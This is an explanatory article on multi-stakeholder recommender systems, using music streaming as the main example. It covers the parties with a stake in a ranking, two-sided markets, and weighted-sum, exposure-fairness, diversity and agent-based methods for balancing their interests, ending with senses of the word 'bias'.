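# Multi-stakeholder recommender systems: whose preferences they serve, and when deliberate bias in ranking is ethical

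## What is a multi-stakeholder recommender system, and who has a stake in it?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show a particular person. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, video sites use them to choose the next clip, and job boards use them to match vacancies with applicants. A recommender is multi-stakeholder when its ranking also takes account of people and organisations other than the person receiving the recommendations, such as the makers of the items or the company that runs the service. *Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2020), the main survey of the field, defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect the delivery of recommendations or is affected by it.

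That definition is very broad, so a concrete example helps. Music streaming is a convenient one because many people earn money from a single song and a listener can hear only one song at a time.

### From catalogue to playlist

Suppose a listener opens a streaming app and taps a personalised playlist of thirty tracks. The catalogue holds tens of millions, too many for any service to run a detailed model on each one before the music starts, so the service chooses the thirty in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes three: candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking.

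Candidate generation is fast and rough. One generator might fetch new releases by artists the listener follows, while another fetches tracks popular among people with similar histories. In *Gryphon*, Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) describe a large music service they work on at the Russian internet company Yandex. More than fifteen generators produced 10,000 candidates per request, and a quick filter cut these to 3,000.

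A slower and more precise model then scores each surviving track by predicting how the listener will respond, such as whether she will play it to the end, skip it or save it. These predictions are based mostly on engagement, meaning measurable behaviour that the service treats as a signal of interest. Spotify builds what it calls a "taste profile" from searching, listening, skipping and saving, and also uses a listener's language, age, device and approximate location. The resulting score estimates the track's relevance, meaning how well it suits her. A service that predicts several responses also has to decide how much each one counts.

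Re-ranking reorders the sorted list to meet further aims. It might drop a track the listener has said she dislikes, move newer releases up, or stop one artist from filling the first ten places. Google mentions diversity, freshness and fairness as aims at this stage.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives much the same account, but adds an initial moderation stage that removes items breaking the platform's rules. It describes the output, however, as the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals". Both descriptions can fit the same code. The platform chooses which responses the model predicts and what the re-ranking step promotes, and a platform that wants satisfied listeners will choose differently from one that wants cheap streams.

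Generative models are changing the early stages. In a seven-day test on 4% of eligible users, Tikhonovich and colleagues replaced all the generators and the filter with one generative model that supplied 1,000 candidates. The service still needed its final ranker, and total listening time did not change significantly (+0.25%). *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that proposes podcast episodes for later ranking. Engineers can steer it toward familiar or unfamiliar shows by changing a word in its instructions, without retraining it. In tests involving millions of users, it raised listening outside people's regular shows by up to 5.4% and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. A service can therefore deliberately favour some items from the first stage, and a track that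 no generator proposes cannot be recommended later, however well it would have scored.

### What the best list for the listener leaves out

For most of its history, academic research on recommenders has aimed only to find the items the user will like best. Abdollahpouri and colleagues trace this to the first research systems, which recommended free newsgroup posts, or films, music and restaurants in which the system had no commercial role. The people running these systems therefore earned no more from one recommendation than from another.

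The usual measures rest on the same assumption. A researcher counts how many of the recommended items each user liked and averages over all users. The average can be high even when people with unusual tastes get poor lists, and it doesn't measure how the musicians fare. If a playlist has thirty tracks, swapping the thirtieth- and thirty-first-ranked tracks would make almost no difference to the listener, but it would decide which artist gets on the playlist. Over millions of playlists, such differences determine exposure, the share of users' attention that an item can expect from its positions.

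An earlier paper by the survey's authors, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, states the contrast formally. A recommender is a function f(u, i, R) that takes a user u, an item i and the record R of past interactions, and returns a number for sorting. Write r(u, i) for the user's recorded response to an item, such as a rating. In a user-oriented system the function predicts preference, so it should preserve order:

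if r(u, i) ≥ r(u, j), then f(u, i, R) ≥ f(u, j, R).

A multi-stakeholder system need not satisfy this condition. It may place track i below track j even though the listener prefers i, because j comes from a new artist whom the service wants people to hear. The number is then only a sorting score, with the listener's preference as one input. A listener who sees only the finished playlist cannot tell which kind of score produced it.

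### The parties

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) offers the fullest classification, with six types of stakeholder illustrated by a hypothetical streaming service. Like much of the technical literature, it uses "consumers" for users and "system" for the platform. The table follows the streaming example for the first five parties and adds two rows.

| Party | In music streaming | What it wants | How one could measure it |
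|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Listeners | Enjoyment, wellbeing, personal development | Ratings, reviews, sharing, knowledge of music |
| Providers | Labels, artists | Income, a growing market, help in planning releases | Revenue, exposure, listening trends |
| Upstream parties | Songwriters | Income, reputation, recognition | Royalties, exposure, playlist inclusion |
| Platform | The streaming service | Income, loyal customers | Revenue, customer retention, user feedback |
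| Downstream parties | Concert venues | Income, a growing market, help in planning schedules | Sales of tickets and merchandise, concertgoer feedback |
| Third parties | Regulators, the wider society | Fair treatment of local music and of female artists | Share of recommendations going to each |
| Advertisers | Companies that buy audio or display ads | Attention from a chosen audience | Ads heard, clicks, resulting sales |

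Recommendations affect upstream parties through the provider. A songwriter, for example, collects royalties when the service recommends someone else's recording of the song. The boundary between upstream parties and providers is a little blurred. Burke and colleagues' table puts the artist upstream with the songwriter and treats the label as the provider, but it is simpler to count everyone who makes or supplies the recording as a provider. Downstream parties are affected by what the user does with a recommendation. When a teacher picks a children's book from a recommended list, the children and their parents are downstream.

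Burke and colleagues use "third party" only for those who have an interest in the system but no direct dealings with it, such as an agency that polices discrimination in hiring. The aims in the third-party row come from *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020), which suggests that society or the law may have a stake in how a music service treats local artists and women. In a looser sense, songwriters, venues and regulators are third parties, because recommendations affect them but they neither receive the recommendations nor supply the items.

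Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, also count the "subjects" of items as stakeholders, for example a community that a news article describes. They warn that the word "stakeholder" is contested because it hides differences in power. The table can obscure these differences too, because it gives the songwriter and the streaming service a row each, although only the service can change the ranking.

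Some measures are also harder to obtain than others. Platforms already record revenue and retention, but measuring wellbeing requires surveys or a better method. Burke and colleagues point out that the datasets researchers usually use to test recommenders contain little or no information about anyone except users.

*Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Burke and Abdollahpouri, 2017) treats advertisers as an unusual kind of provider rather than as a separate type in this classification. A record label is content if its song reaches anyone likely to enjoy it, while an advertiser specifies the audience it wants and pays to reach it. That payment gives the platform its own reason to show the item.

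### One platform, several sides

Economists had a theory of such businesses before recommender researchers studied them. Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, describe platforms that enable two groups to interact and must get both "on board". By their definition, if a platform charges the buyer a and the seller b for each interaction, the market is two-sided when the number of interactions depends on how the total a + b is split, not only on its size. The split of a sales tax doesn't affect the number of sales, at least in the textbook case, because buyer and seller adjust the price to offset it. The restaurant booking service OpenTable, which charges restaurants for each reservation and diners nothing, is two-sided because diners would book less if they had to pay, even if restaurants got a matching discount.

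Platforms of this kind depend on network effects, meaning that the service becomes more or less valuable to one person as other people join. *Strategies for Two-Sided Markets*, by Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, distinguishes effects across sides from effects within a side. On a streaming service, the cross-side effects between musicians and listeners are positive, because more listeners attract musicians and more music attracts listeners. Advertising tends to have a negative cross-side effect, since audiences generally prefer fewer ads. Within a side, each additional musician competes for the same places on the playlist.

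A platform often profits from charging one group little or nothing, because that group attracts another that will pay. Eisenmann and colleagues call these the "subsidy side" and the "money side". Web search engines, for example, are free for users and charge advertisers.

Spotify earns money from both subscriptions and advertising. It had 788 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, of whom 306 million subscribed (Houghton, 2026, *Spotify Q3 2026*). Revenue for the quarter was €4.487 billion from subscriptions and €482 million from the advertising-supported service (杨, 2026, *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元*, DoNews), or a little under €15 per subscriber and about €1 per free listener. Free listeners are the subsidy side, but most of the money comes from subscribers rather than advertisers. Conclusions about search engines or social networks, where advertisers may pay for nearly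 everything, may therefore not apply to Spotify.

A platform can use rankings, like prices, to attract participants. Burke and Abdollahpouri give the example of Etsy, a marketplace for craft goods that needs sellers as well as buyers. Such a platform might mix new sellers with established ones in its lists, even if shoppers would click slightly more on the established ones. New sellers then get exposure instead of a discount, and shoppers see lists that appeal to them slightly less.

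### Where interests collide

These interests often align. A listener who finds her playlists dull may cancel, and then the service loses a subscriber and the artists lose part of their audience. Abdollahpouri and colleagues cite several studies in which recommendations tuned to users' preferences also raised sales or clicks, and they doubt that recommending only the most profitable items would pay in the long run. The interests conflict at the margin, where a small loss to one party brings a larger gain to another.

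The obvious conflict between listener and platform is over cost. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whatever she plays, so if some tracks cost the service less than others, it gains by steering her toward the cheaper ones. Spotify says that it prioritises listener satisfaction but that "commercial considerations, such as the cost of content" may influence what it recommends. Burke and colleagues call such openness rare in the industry. Evidence is needed to establish how far platforms act on these incentives. The conflict is starker in online dating, where the best outcome for a user is to meet someone quickly and never need the service again.

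Listeners and musicians want different things from an unfamiliar song. A new band needs strangers to try its music, but a tired listener may want only songs she already loves.

Musicians' interests can conflict with the platform's over popularity and money. In Burke and colleagues' example, the platform earns more by favouring popular artists, while lesser-known artists who are trying to build an audience lose visibility. Spotify's Discovery Mode lets an artist or label mark a song as a priority, which makes the algorithm more likely to recommend it. In return, Spotify takes a commission on that song's streams wherever the feature is active. Spotify says it recommends only songs that a listener is very likely to enjoy. Even so, artists who decline the offer have to compete for recommendations with songs that have been prioritised.

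Advertisers want interruptions that listeners would rather avoid, and musicians earn no streams while an ad plays. Advertisers' interests also conflict with the platform's. On the figures above, Spotify gains a good deal when a free listener starts to pay, but advertisers lose that listener.

A rule that guaranteed local music a share of recommendations would create a conflict between third parties and listeners who prefer foreign hits. It would also take recommendation slots from foreign labels, and the platform would have to comply whether or not doing so was profitable.

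Members of the same stakeholder group can also compete with each other. Recommending a hit song to one listener doesn't deprive others of it, as Abdollahpouri and colleagues observe, but recommending a good job to one applicant gives the other applicants a stronger rival.

### How the field began, and what it has to settle

The word "stakeholder" entered management writing in the early 1960s as a play on "stockholder". Recommender researchers adopted it much later, though several groups had already faced the problem. Designers of dating services needed matches that both people would accept, retailers' researchers experimented with adding profit to the ranking, and search engines auctioned places to advertisers. Burke and colleagues date the term "multistakeholder recommendation" to 2017, but *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (Burke, 2017) cites a 2016 workshop paper with "Multi-Stakeholder"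 in its title. The 2020 survey brought this work together.

In that 2017 paper Burke wrote that "the system owner is the one whose utility should be maximized". The owner takes other parties' interests into account because the platform needs those parties to stay, because the law requires it, or because the organisation has a social mission. Eight years later Burke co-authored *Recommending With, Not For*, which objects that designers still decide what counts as good, and argues that users and providers should help to design the systems that affect them. The two positions are compatible because the first is mainly about how platforms work and the second is about how they should work. But they leave open whose preferences ought to count in a ranking, and who may decide.

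They also leave open how a platform may change a user's list to benefit others. Once a ranking gives weight to any other interest, some items will rank higher than the user's predicted preferences alone would place them. Whether a platform may deliberately bias a ranking this way, and whether it sometimes must, depends on the purpose of the bias and who is made worse off by it.

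## How does a ranking combine the interests of several parties?

A platform can combine interests by scoring each item separately for each party and ranking items by the weighted sum of those scores. It can also rank items by relevance, subject to constraints such as a minimum amount of exposure for each provider. Both methods are usually forms of re-ranking, which is probably the most common way to balance several aims, according to *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022).

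### Weighted sums

For one user and one provider, the sum is

score = (1 − λ) × user relevance + λ × provider value.

The platform sets λ (lambda), a number from 0 (only relevance counts) to 1 (only provider value counts). The platform decides what provider value includes, such as expected royalties or a bonus for artists whom few people have heard. It can also replace provider value with its own profit. Advertising auctions similarly include the advertiser's bid in the score.

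Suppose three tracks compete for the top of a playlist:

| Track | User relevance | Provider value | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | **0.78** |

Track A scores 0.90 − 0.80λ and B scores 0.85 − 0.25λ, so B overtakes A when λ reaches 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Track C scores 0.60 + 0.30λ and overtakes B at 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45.

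The two changes differ in how much the provider gains for the relevance the user loses. Replacing A with B lowers relevance to the user by 0.05 and gives the provider 0.50, ten times as much. Replacing B with C lowers relevance by 0.25 and gives the provider 0.30, only 1.2 times as much. The user's losses also come in jumps. Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.45 doesn't change the top place, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.46 makes the user lose five times as much relevance as the first change did. An engineer who raises λ in small steps and sees no harm could easily conclude, wrongly, that the next step is safe.

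The platform gives up relevance whenever it gains at least (1 − λ)/λ units of provider value for each unit of relevance lost. At λ = 0.2 the minimum gain is four units, so the platform accepts the move from A to B and refuses the move from B to C.

The rate depends on the units, though. Platforms often rescale each set of scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If these three tracks are rescaled this way, B overtakes A at a λ of about 0.21 instead of 0.09, and C overtakes B at about 0.69. At a λ of 0.15, B ranks first on the original scores, but A ranks first on the rescaled ones. Two platforms with the same λ may therefore treat their users quite differently.

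Tracks A, B and C all lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other. A track D with relevance 0.80 and provider value 0.50 would not be on the frontier, because B is better for both parties. D can therefore be rejected without weighing users against providers, but choosing among A, B and C requires that judgement, which λ expresses.

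A weighted sum can also miss part of the frontier. Track E, with 0.70 on both measures, is more relevant than C and more valuable to its provider than B, so no track in the list beats it on both. Yet no weight will select E, because it scores 0.70 at every λ and the better of B and C never scores below 0.73. A platform could find E by using a constraint instead of a weight, such as choosing the most relevant track with a provider value of at least 0.65. It could also randomise, showing B to half of its users and C to the other half. If the two groups have similar tastes, average relevance is 0.725 and average provider value is 0.75, both higher than E's.

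Each additional party adds a term to the ranking formula. In Jannach's example of a hotel-booking site, the guest wants a cheap room near the centre, owners want enough exposure to fill their rooms, and the platform earns more commission if it recommends slightly more expensive hotels. These aims need not conflict much. Jannach cites two simple profit-aware rules that raised profit from cross-selling without much loss of accuracy, and an experiment in which making playlists more musically coherent sometimes made them more accurate too.

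### Limits on exposure

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) combines constraints with randomisation. Its main example is a website that shows employers a list of six applicants for a software job. Three are men, with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three are women, with relevance 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A relevance of 0.77 means 77% of employers who run the search would find that applicant suitable. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women.

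People look mostly at the top of a list. A common assumption is that position j receives exposure

v(j) = 1/log₂(1 + j),

which gives 1 for the top place and about 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36 for the rest. The men then average 0.71 and the women 0.39, so a gap of 0.03 in average relevance becomes a gap of 0.32 in average exposure. Singh and Joachims put the women's shortfall at 30%, but on their own curve it is 45%.

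No single order can close this gap completely. Even if one man came first and the other two came last, the men would average 0.58 and the women 0.52, because the top place is worth so much. Singh and Joachims therefore look for a probability distribution over rankings:

1. Let P(i, j) be the probability that applicant i appears in position j. The exposure of applicant i is the sum of P(i, j) × v(j) over all positions.
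2. Choose the probabilities that maximise usefulness to employers, which is the sum of u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j) over all applicants and positions, where u(i) is the applicant's relevance. Every applicant needs exactly one position and every position exactly one applicant, so the probabilities for each must add up to 1.
3. Add the fairness rule as a further equation, for example that the average exposure of the women equals that of the men.
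4. Break the resulting table of probabilities into a mixture of ordinary rankings, and show each employer one of them at random.

Steps 2 and 3 are linear in the probabilities, so standard software can find the best solution quickly. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that step 4 is always possible. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same order.

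For the six applicants, a coin toss can equalize the exposure of men and women. Every employer sees a ranking that alternates between the two groups, and the toss decides whether a man or a woman comes first, so each order goes to half of the employers. Each group's best applicant always appears before the rest of that group. Both groups then average an exposure of 0.55. The rankings are only slightly less useful to employers. In a run with almost identical relevances, Singh and Joachims' usefulness score fell from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%.

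Equal exposure reduced usefulness so little only because the applicants were so similar in relevance. This rule, called demographic parity, ignores relevance. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would produce the same alternating lists, and usefulness would fall by about a fifth. Two other rules take relevance into account. One gives each group exposure in proportion to its average relevance, and the other gives each group expected clicks in that proportion. On a set of news articles from two sources, ranking by relevance already came close to satisfying the proportional-exposure rule, so imposing it reduced usefulness by almost nothing. Demographic parity moved the second source's highest-ranked article from fifth place to first or second.

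Rules that are fair to groups can still be unfair to individuals. In the coin-toss solution, the highest-ranked man gets more than twice the exposure of the third man, although he is only 0.02 more relevant. The calculation also depends on the assumed attention curve. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts, so a list may be less fair in practice than the calculation suggests. People still have to decide which groups matter, which of the three rules suits the case, and how much usefulness is worth losing.

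### Keeping accounts over time

Instead of randomising, a platform can remember who has missed out and make it up to them later. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply this idea to individual providers. Their standard is that attention should be proportional to relevance over a whole series of rankings. If A(i) is the total attention that provider i has received so far and R(i) is the provider's total relevance, the ratio A(i)/R(i) should be the same for everyone. After rescaling both quantities so that each adds up to 1 in every ranking, they measure

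unfairness = Σ |A(i) − R(i)|,

summed over all providers. Researchers call this amortised fairness, by analogy with spreading a cost over time.

On a hypothetical rental site, guests look only at the top result, and flat X has 60% of the relevance while flat Y has 40%. If X always comes first, it gets all the attention, and unfairness grows by 0.8 with every search. Suppose the platform instead picks, before each search, the order that leaves the running total of unfairness lowest. The top result is then X, Y, X, Y and X over five searches. X has been on top three times and Y twice, in proportion to their relevance, so the total unfairness is zero.

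Guests who see Y first get a slightly worse result, so Biega and colleagues add a quality floor, θ (theta). Each reordered list must keep at least a fraction θ of the quality of the list sorted by relevance. At θ = 0 the platform can use any order, and at θ = 1 it can only make swaps that lose no quality. For the two flats, putting Y first keeps about 62% of the quality by their measure, so a floor of 0.7 would always rule it out and X would keep all the attention.

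Biega and colleagues tried the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' review scores as relevance. When they repeated the same relevance-sorted ranking 20,000 times, unfairness rose steadily. With no quality floor and all attention going to the top result, unfairness returned almost to zero each time the method had cycled every listing through the top position. Because the scores were so close together, this shuffling often reduced ranking quality only slightly. It worked much less well on artificial data in which relevance dropped steeply from one item to the next, where any quality floor of 0.5 or more blocked every change.

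In Geneva, one round of turns took 1,728 rankings, one for each listing in the data. Fairness over that period may do little for a host who needs a booking this month. People who appear in few rankings wait even longer, as Biega and colleagues found with people who answer questions on Stack Exchange. *What's in a Query* (2025) also balances attention over a stream of different searches, reordering the results of each without knowing what people will search for next.

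Someone has to choose the floor, the period over which the attention providers receive should match what they deserve, and whether to add up attention by listing or by company. If it is added up by company, larger companies earn more exposure, and Biega and colleagues leave it to policy whether that is fair. They treat the system's predicted relevance as a measure of what a provider deserves. Where that seems wrong, as in a list of election candidates, they suggest giving everyone equal attention.

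### A guaranteed minimum

*FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that gives providers a minimum number of recommendations and gives users lists that leave them little reason to envy one another. The paper compares the guarantee for providers to a minimum wage, which sets a floor under earnings without making them equal.

This example assumes that each provider has one item and every place on a list counts equally. If m users each receive k recommendations, n providers share mk places, so the most places a platform could guarantee each provider is mk/n, rounded down.

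The algorithm, also called FairRec, has two phases. In the first, it creates that number of copies of each item, and users take turns receiving the most relevant available item not already on their list. When the copies run out or a user has nothing left to pick, the second phase fills any gaps with each user's most relevant remaining items, without limiting copies.

In a small example, three listeners all like artist X best, then Y, then Z, and each gets a list of two. Sorting by relevance gives everyone X and Y, so Z appears on no list. FairRec makes two copies of each artist. In the first round, listeners 1 and 2 receive X, and listener 3 receives Y. In the second round, listener 1 receives the last copy of Y, and the others receive Z. Each artist now appears on two lists. Listener 3, with Y and Z, would prefer listener 1's X and Y, but would no longer envy that list if X were removed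 from it. Patro and colleagues prove that any such envy can always be eliminated by removing one item from the other person's list. They also prove that every provider gets at least one recommendation and at least n − k providers get the full minimum.

The minimum guarantees each item less exposure when the catalogue is large. One dataset covers 11,172 users and 855 businesses around Manhattan on Google's local listings. With twenty recommendations per user, the minimum is 261 appearances. Another dataset covers 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists on the music site Last.fm. With the same number of recommendations per user, the minimum there is two, and with fewer than ten it is zero. On a streaming service with tens of millions of tracks, the minimum for each track could easily be zero.

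When Patro and colleagues sorted by predicted relevance, exposure was very unequal: the less visible half of providers got between 5% and 32% of it, depending on the dataset and the way of predicting relevance. FairRec made the shares far more equal and kept users' predicted satisfaction close to its maximum. Much of the burden fell on popular providers, and the average loss of exposure across all providers reached about 20%, counting those who gained as losing nothing. Recommending whoever had the least exposure so far made the shares even more equal, but it gave users much worse lists.

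The platform can choose to promise only a fraction α (alpha) of the largest possible minimum. Raising α made exposure more equal, took more from popular providers and lowered users' average satisfaction, so α plays much the same role as λ. The theorem holds for any order of turns, but the order decides who ends up in the position of listener 3 in the example above. A revised version in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) lets users swap items to remove cycles of envy, and it improves the results for users while keeping the same guarantees. The original treats the twentieth place as equal to the first, so a provider could receive the full minimum at the bottom of lists that few people read to the end.

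### Diversity, novelty and exploration

Some departures from the relevance order are meant to benefit the user. A playlist of the thirty highest-scoring songs may be dull if the songs are nearly identical. Singh and Joachims distinguish diversity methods, which change how usefulness to the user is defined, from fairness constraints, which give rights to the items being ranked.

Maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed for text search, builds a list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item with the highest value of

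(1 − μ) × relevance − μ × similarity to the closest item already chosen.

Suppose a playlist already contains a song, and two candidates remain. One is a live version of the same song, with relevance 0.88 and similarity 0.95. The other is a different song, with relevance 0.75 and similarity 0.20. The live version ranks higher when μ (mu) is below about 0.15, and the different song ranks higher when μ is above that. Besides choosing μ, the designer also has to define similarity. It could be based on tempo, language or label, and each definition produces a different kind of variety.

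Calibration compares the list with the user's history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. If a system could predict only the genre of the next film, "romance" would be right 70% of the time, so the most accurate list of ten would contain ten romances, even though 30% of the films in the user's history are action films. A calibrated list would have seven romances and three action films.

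To get there, the system maximises

(1 − w) × total relevance − w × Σ p(g) ln(p(g)/q(g)),

where p(g) is the share of genre g in the user's history, q(g) is its share in the list, and w is the weight on calibration. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero for the seven-three list, 0.03 for eight romances and two action films, and 0.15 for nine and one. For ten romances it is infinite, so in practice the software blends a little of p into q to keep the number finite.

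Calibration doesn't always add variety, since a person who has watched only romances gets only romances. The designer also has to decide what to match, because the same formula works for genres and for the mix of famous and obscure artists. Calibration also relies on past viewing as the right guide to future lists, although someone may have watched 70 romances because the service kept recommending them. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey that borrows Steck's title, places the technique among many responses to the old complaint that accurate recommendations can be boring.

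Exploration deals with items that the system knows too little about. A new song with few listeners has an unreliable score, and if the platform never shows the song, the score never improves. One simple remedy is to give a small random share of places to new items. Another is to add a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated relevance + c/√n,

where n is the number of times the platform has shown the item and c sets the size of the bonus. Say that 60% of people finish an established song after 1,000 showings, and 50% finish a new one after 10. With c = 0.5 the scores are 0.62 and 0.66, so the new song gets the place. If half of its listeners keep finishing it, the bonus shrinks, and by its nineteenth showing the new song has fallen behind again. If more of them like it, it stays.

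Computer scientists call these methods bandits, after slot machines, because the system learns which songs people like by trying them, as a gambler learns which machine pays best by playing. The first listeners have to hear the bad songs, while later listeners, the artist and the platform benefit when the system finds a good one. The value of c determines how much of this burden the platform puts on the first listeners. Whether added diversity and exploration benefit users in practice is a separate, empirical question.

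### Changing the data or the model instead

The fairness methods above mostly rearrange scores that a model has already produced. *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis, 2026) calls this post-processing and compares it with changes made before or during training. A platform can change the training data, for example by adding artificial ratings for obscure items or giving women artists more weight. It can also change the model's training objective so that the recommendations serve providers as well as users.

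Post-processing is popular because it works on an existing system without retraining. Building fairness into the training can give stronger guarantees, but engineers often have to redesign the model. Correcting the data may achieve little if the unfairness arises later, when the platform assigns ranking positions. Outsiders also find it harder to detect a change to the training data than a weight λ in the final re-ranking step. If a platform has trained a model to favour certain providers, the relevance scores themselves are biased, so comparing the final ranking with the order by relevance would not reveal the bias.

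Scarce items need different treatment. If a concert has only 200 seats, recommending it to thousands of fans leaves most of them disappointed. Shafiloo and colleagues describe methods that record which users missed out and give them priority next time, much as amortised fairness does for providers. One recent system, EQUALI, keeps these records for both users and providers.

The survey finds no widely accepted way to measure fairness to all parties at once. Researchers report separate numbers for users, providers and perhaps revenue, and the method that scores best on one may not score best on another. Most tests also use stored data. The 0.4% loss for employers and the small loss for FairRec's users are losses in *predicted* relevance, which give little evidence of whether real people would notice the change, mind it or leave.

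### Giving each party an agent

Several research groups have begun to represent the parties with AI agents, programs built on large language models that can read, write and act on a party's behalf. In TriRec, a system from Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking User-Centric Agency*, every item has an agent that writes a short pitch aimed at the particular user. It might stress a CD player's sound quality to a musician and its simple buttons to an older person. The user's agent reads the pitches and scores the items from 0 to 10. The platform then fills the list from the top, choosing for each position k the item with the highest value of

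[α(k) × user score + (1 − α(k)) × fairness gain] × (item value)^10.

This is again a weighted sum, with two additions. The weight α(k) is 1 at the top position and falls toward 0.1 lower down, so fairness mainly influences the lower positions. The last factor favours items that are likely to attract clicks in that position. Gong and colleagues deliberately let the platform control exposure, because anyone bidding for exposure on an item's behalf would have a reason to exaggerate.

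In tests on records of 2,000 users from each of four datasets, covering CDs, films, books and games, TriRec predicted users' choices better than the strongest rival method on all four, and the difference was statistically significant on three. In a larger test with CDs, items with no previous interactions got 5.7% of the exposure in the top ten when the user's agent received only raw catalogue data. A general pitch raised that share to 7.6%, and a personal one raised it to 8.2%.

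Personalizing the pitch helped the items more than the users. It raised the items' exposure but did not significantly improve accuracy over a general pitch, because it made nearly every item sound suitable. The average score rose from 4.47 to 5.37, while the lead of the item the user had actually chosen shrank from 1.07 points to 0.80.

Gong and colleagues found that giving more weight to item value, up to a point, improved results for users, items and fairness together. They take this as a challenge to the idea that these interests must conflict, but two of their design choices may make the interests look more compatible than they are. First, they calculate item value from a predicted click, which depends on how well the item matches the user's tastes, so item value is partly a measure of user relevance. Second, their fairness target is the distribution of exposure in past data, so a ranking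 counts as fair if it reproduces the old pattern of popularity, which they acknowledge is biased.

Of the 200 personal pitches checked in each dataset, 8.5% of those for CDs and 17% of those for films were strongly exaggerated. Allowing only claims that could be confirmed from the catalogue cut these rates to 0.5% and 2%, and kept about nine-tenths of the accuracy gain for new items. Gong and colleagues did not test what happens when sellers try to cheat, as should be expected in a real marketplace.

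Voting is an alternative to adding up scores. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose that each party's agent submit a ranked list and that a voting rule merge the lists. The Borda rule gives each item points for its position in each list. The Copeland rule compares items in pairs and ranks them by how many of these contests they win. The Kemeny rule picks the order that disagrees least with all the lists. The proposal is a framework that they have not yet tested. They prefer voting to negotiation between agents because language models in discussion tend to conform, favour whoever speaks first and give way to the most articulate. A vote also leaves a record that an auditor can check.

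Ranked voting ignores how much each party prefers one track to another. For the three tracks from earlier, the user's agent ranks them A, B, C, and the provider's agent ranks them C, B, A. Borda gives two points for first place and one for second, so all three tracks tie with two points. A weighted sum can take into account that B is only 0.05 worse than A for the user and much better for the provider.

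The number of agents also affects the ranking. In their music example, Forster and colleagues suggest separate agents for lyricists, composers and publishers. If all three ranked the tracks C, B, A against a single user agent, C would win with six points to B's four and A's two. Splitting one party into three has the same effect as raising λ, even if the weights stay the same. The choice of which parties get an agent, and how many, therefore determines much of the outcome.

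In all of these systems, the platform decides the final ranking. Other work gives that decision to an agent acting for the user. In *AgentRecommender* (2026), the agent explores a service's own recommender and shows only the items that meet the user's requirements. In experiments with films, music and shopping, it met requirements that the services' recommenders had not. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes a market in which several platforms send items and explanations to a user's agent and compete for a place on its short list. The agent checks later claims against a record of how earlier recommendations turned out, so overselling can count against a platform later.

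Under this arrangement, a platform's λ affects only which candidates it sends. If the platform favours profitable items too heavily, the agent can drop them or take more from a rival, but it can't recover a good item that no platform sent. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that an agent working across platforms could model a user's tastes more accurately than any single platform does. For the same reason, it would hold a more complete record of the user's behaviour than any of them, which the paper treats as an unprecedented privacy risk.

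## What counts as bias in a ranking, and is there an unbiased one?

The methods described so far all move a ranking away from the order by relevance. Whether the new ranking or the original order counts as biased depends on which of several meanings of "bias" is used, and a ranking that is unbiased in one sense is often biased in another.

### Three senses of the word

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its errors tend to go in one direction. If a music service consistently predicts that 60% of listeners will finish a song in Welsh when 70% do, its predictions are biased against Welsh songs, even if nobody intends this.

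Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or social. For example, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population, but they don't show whether either profession deviates from a moral standard. That depends on the standard and on why the shares are so uneven.

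The philosopher Thomas Kelly similarly argues in *Bias* (2022) that objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, so a referee who makes random mistakes is bad at the job but not biased. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a referee could misapply one rule in the same way to both teams. Those errors are systematic, yet most people would call the referee incompetent rather than biased. The objection has less force for rankings because places are limited. A systematic error that pushes some songs down has to push others up, so it always favours somebody.

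Under a narrower definition from computer ethics, a system is biased only if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. For Danks and London, by contrast, a bias can be harmless or even desirable.

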